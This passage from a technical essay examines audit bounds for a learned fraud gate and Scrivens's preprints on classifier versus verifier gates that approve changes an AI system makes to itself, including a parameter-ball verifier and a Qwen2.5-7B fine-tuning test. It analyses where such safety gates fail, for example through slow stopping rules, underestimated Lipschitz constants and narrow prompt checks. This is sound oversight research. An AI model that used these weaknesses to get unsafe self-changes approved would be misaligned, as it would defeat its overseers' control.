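### Audits and changing policies

The usual confidence bounds apply when the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Operators would rather check the bound as results come in and stop once it is low enough. With a 95% bound, this raises the probability of a false claim above 5%, because the bound could be too low by chance at any of the checks.

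An anytime-valid bound holds at every stopping point simultaneously. The operator can build one by dividing the 5% among the looks, as with the smoothing error. Suppose the operator looks after every audited allow and gives look number n a share of 0.05/(n(n + 1)), so that the shares add up to 0.05. If the first 1,000 audited allows contain no errors, the bound is 1.7%, compared with 0.30% for a sample of fixed size. If the operator looks only after 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 allows, and so on, doubling each time, the bound after the same 1,000 allows is 0.60%.

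Delattre and colleagues' 2.1% bound is of this kind, and they reached it after 500 to 1,000 audits. In the same experiment, they report the gate's baseline false-allow rate as 28% to 34%. That rate is probably a share of the fraudulent transactions, since only about 3.5% of the transactions in the data are fraudulent.

Delattre and colleagues pair the bound with a rule that stops the gate when the audit no longer supports the guarantee. In a constructed test, the false-allow rate jumped from 2% to 12%, and the rule stopped the gate 9,881 audits later. About 1,200 of those audited allows would have been false. If the operator audited one allow in a hundred, about 119,000 false allows would have gone through before the gate stopped. The rule is slow because it uses the whole audit history, so earlier good results offset recent bad ones. They therefore add a second monitor that compares a recent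 window of audits with an earlier one. It should react faster, but it also has to wait for labels, which may take weeks if they depend on fraud reports.

Drift can occur even if the gate doesn't change. Suppose the policy limit in the running example drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The gate still certifies every observed score below 0.56, but the new policy permits the whole neighbourhood only for observed scores up to 0.40. If scores are spread evenly, the share of false certified allows rises from 10.7% to about 29%, although every certificate is still valid.

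Delattre and colleagues tested the gate on a policy whose threshold it had not seen in training. Under attack, the uncertified gate's false-allow rate rose from 1.7% to 47.5%, while the certified rate stayed at zero. The extra distance that the certificate requires was probably larger than the shift in the threshold, but a larger shift could exceed it. The rates also appear to be based on about 120 records, so the true certified rate could be several per cent.

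An exact check avoids this kind of drift because it applies the new rule as soon as the operator installs it. With a learned gate, the operator has to retrain the gate and start a new audit, because the earlier evidence was about the old gate and the old policy.

### Gates that approve changes to an AI system

Accumulated risk matters even more when a gate decides which changes an AI system may make to itself, because an unsafe change may affect everything that follows. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that classifiers cannot keep the total risk bounded while approving an unlimited number of good changes, but verifiers can. Scrivens (2026) reports the experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. Both are single-author preprints that list no journal or conference,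 so there is no sign that either has passed peer review.

In this setting, the gate's input is θ, the list of the system's parameters after a proposed change. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks for two things:

- The sum of all δₙ is finite, which bounds the total risk.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so that the gate keeps approving good changes.

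The theorem assumes that the classifier uses only some features of θ, and that the safe and unsafe distributions of these features overlap in the sense that any set of feature values with probability zero among unsafe changes also has probability zero among safe ones. Both distributions must stay the same over time, and the ratio of their densities must not have too heavy a tail. δₙ must fall at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p > 1.

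The proof has two steps. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β < 1

where C depends on how different the two distributions are. If δₙ ≤ c/nᵖ, then TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ). The assumption about the tail allows a choice of β with pβ > 1, so the sum of the TPRₙ is finite as well.

If safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts 9.2% of safe ones. When δ, the fraction of unsafe changes accepted, is one in a million, it accepts only 0.009% of safe changes. With a total risk allowance of 1 over a million steps, the expected number of accepted safe changes is at most 87, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of the safe changes.

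This does not rule out unlimited approvals in general. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem fails when the risk allowance shrinks more slowly, as in δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is still finite. In the example with normal distributions, the best classifier then satisfies both conditions. Its TPRₙ exceeds δₙ by a factor that eventually outgrows ln² n, so TPRₙ eventually exceeds 1/n and its sum is infinite. The ceiling of 87 also rises without limit as the number of steps grows. The mathematics supports the narrower claim that classifiers of this kind approve good changes very slowly under a tight risk allowance.

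#### The ball verifier

The proposed alternative is the margin test with parameters in place of inputs. Start from a controller θ₀ that somebody has already verified as safe, for example one that steers a robot past obstacles in a fixed list of scenarios. Let m be its smallest distance from any obstacle, and let L bound how far the robot's path can move per unit change in the parameters. The verifier accepts θ when

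‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in those scenarios. Every accepted change is safe, and δₙ is zero.

The ball verifier also maps θ to accept or reject, but the theorem does not rule it out, because the overlap assumption fails for the parameters themselves. The ball around θ₀ contains only safe controllers. If the assumption held for θ, no rule could accept safe changes with zero risk. A classifier whose only feature was the distance from θ₀ could make exactly the same decisions as the verifier by setting its threshold at m/L.

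The two gates therefore differ mainly in the information available to them. The verifier has a safe starting point, a measured margin and a valid Lipschitz bound, all defined by an executable specification, whereas the classifier has labelled examples and features that discard this information. According to Scrivens, the impossibility does not apply when updates are restricted to a region verified in advance, and the ball is such a region.

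#### What the experiments compare

Scrivens tested eighteen classifier set-ups on a simulated robot whose controller has 240 parameters. All failed the two conditions, including a deep network that classified every training example correctly. But most used a fixed threshold, so their risk per step did not shrink, and for any gate with a constant positive δ, the total risk is infinite. The experiments show that these classifiers were poor at this task, but they don't test what a classifier could achieve with a threshold that tightens over time.

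The ball verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes with no false accepts, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. At the classifiers' scale, the verifier is safe because it rejects virtually every change. Scrivens gives its acceptance rate there as less than one in a million, and the formula in the theory paper gives a rate near 10⁻²⁶⁸.

Unlimited approvals also may not bring unlimited improvement, because every approved controller lies inside one small ball. Searching within a ball raised the robot's performance by about 3%. To go further, Scrivens moves the centre to a better controller, runs the resource-intensive safety check there, and draws a new ball. Repeating this for ten balls improved a simulated robot arm without a false accept. With obstacles added, one of five runs produced six false accepts in 400 checks, although the verifier's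 error rate should have been zero. The radii were calculated from a Lipschitz constant estimated by sampling, and such an estimate can be too low.

In the largest test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The model counted as safe if it passed a check with ten adversarial prompts. The ball accepted 158 steps, and the model passed the check on the other 42. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball accepted 151 steps, the model failed the check on 20 of the other 49, and the final model did not count as safe. Either the procedure kept changes that had failed the check, or the ball accepted an unsafe one.

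The margin in this test appears to be the share of prompts that the model passes. That share changes in jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the proof for the robot does not apply. In a smaller test with GPT-2, Scrivens counted a model as safe if its perplexity on held-out text, a standard measure of prediction error, was at most twice its earlier value. A model could meet that definition and still give dangerous answers.

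The verifier avoids the classifier's trade-off only where someone has supplied a correct specification and a valid bound. For the robot, the specification is a list of obstacles and scenarios, and the guarantee covers only those. For the language model, it was a list of ten prompts, and failures appeared in the 50-prompt run that had not appeared with those ten.
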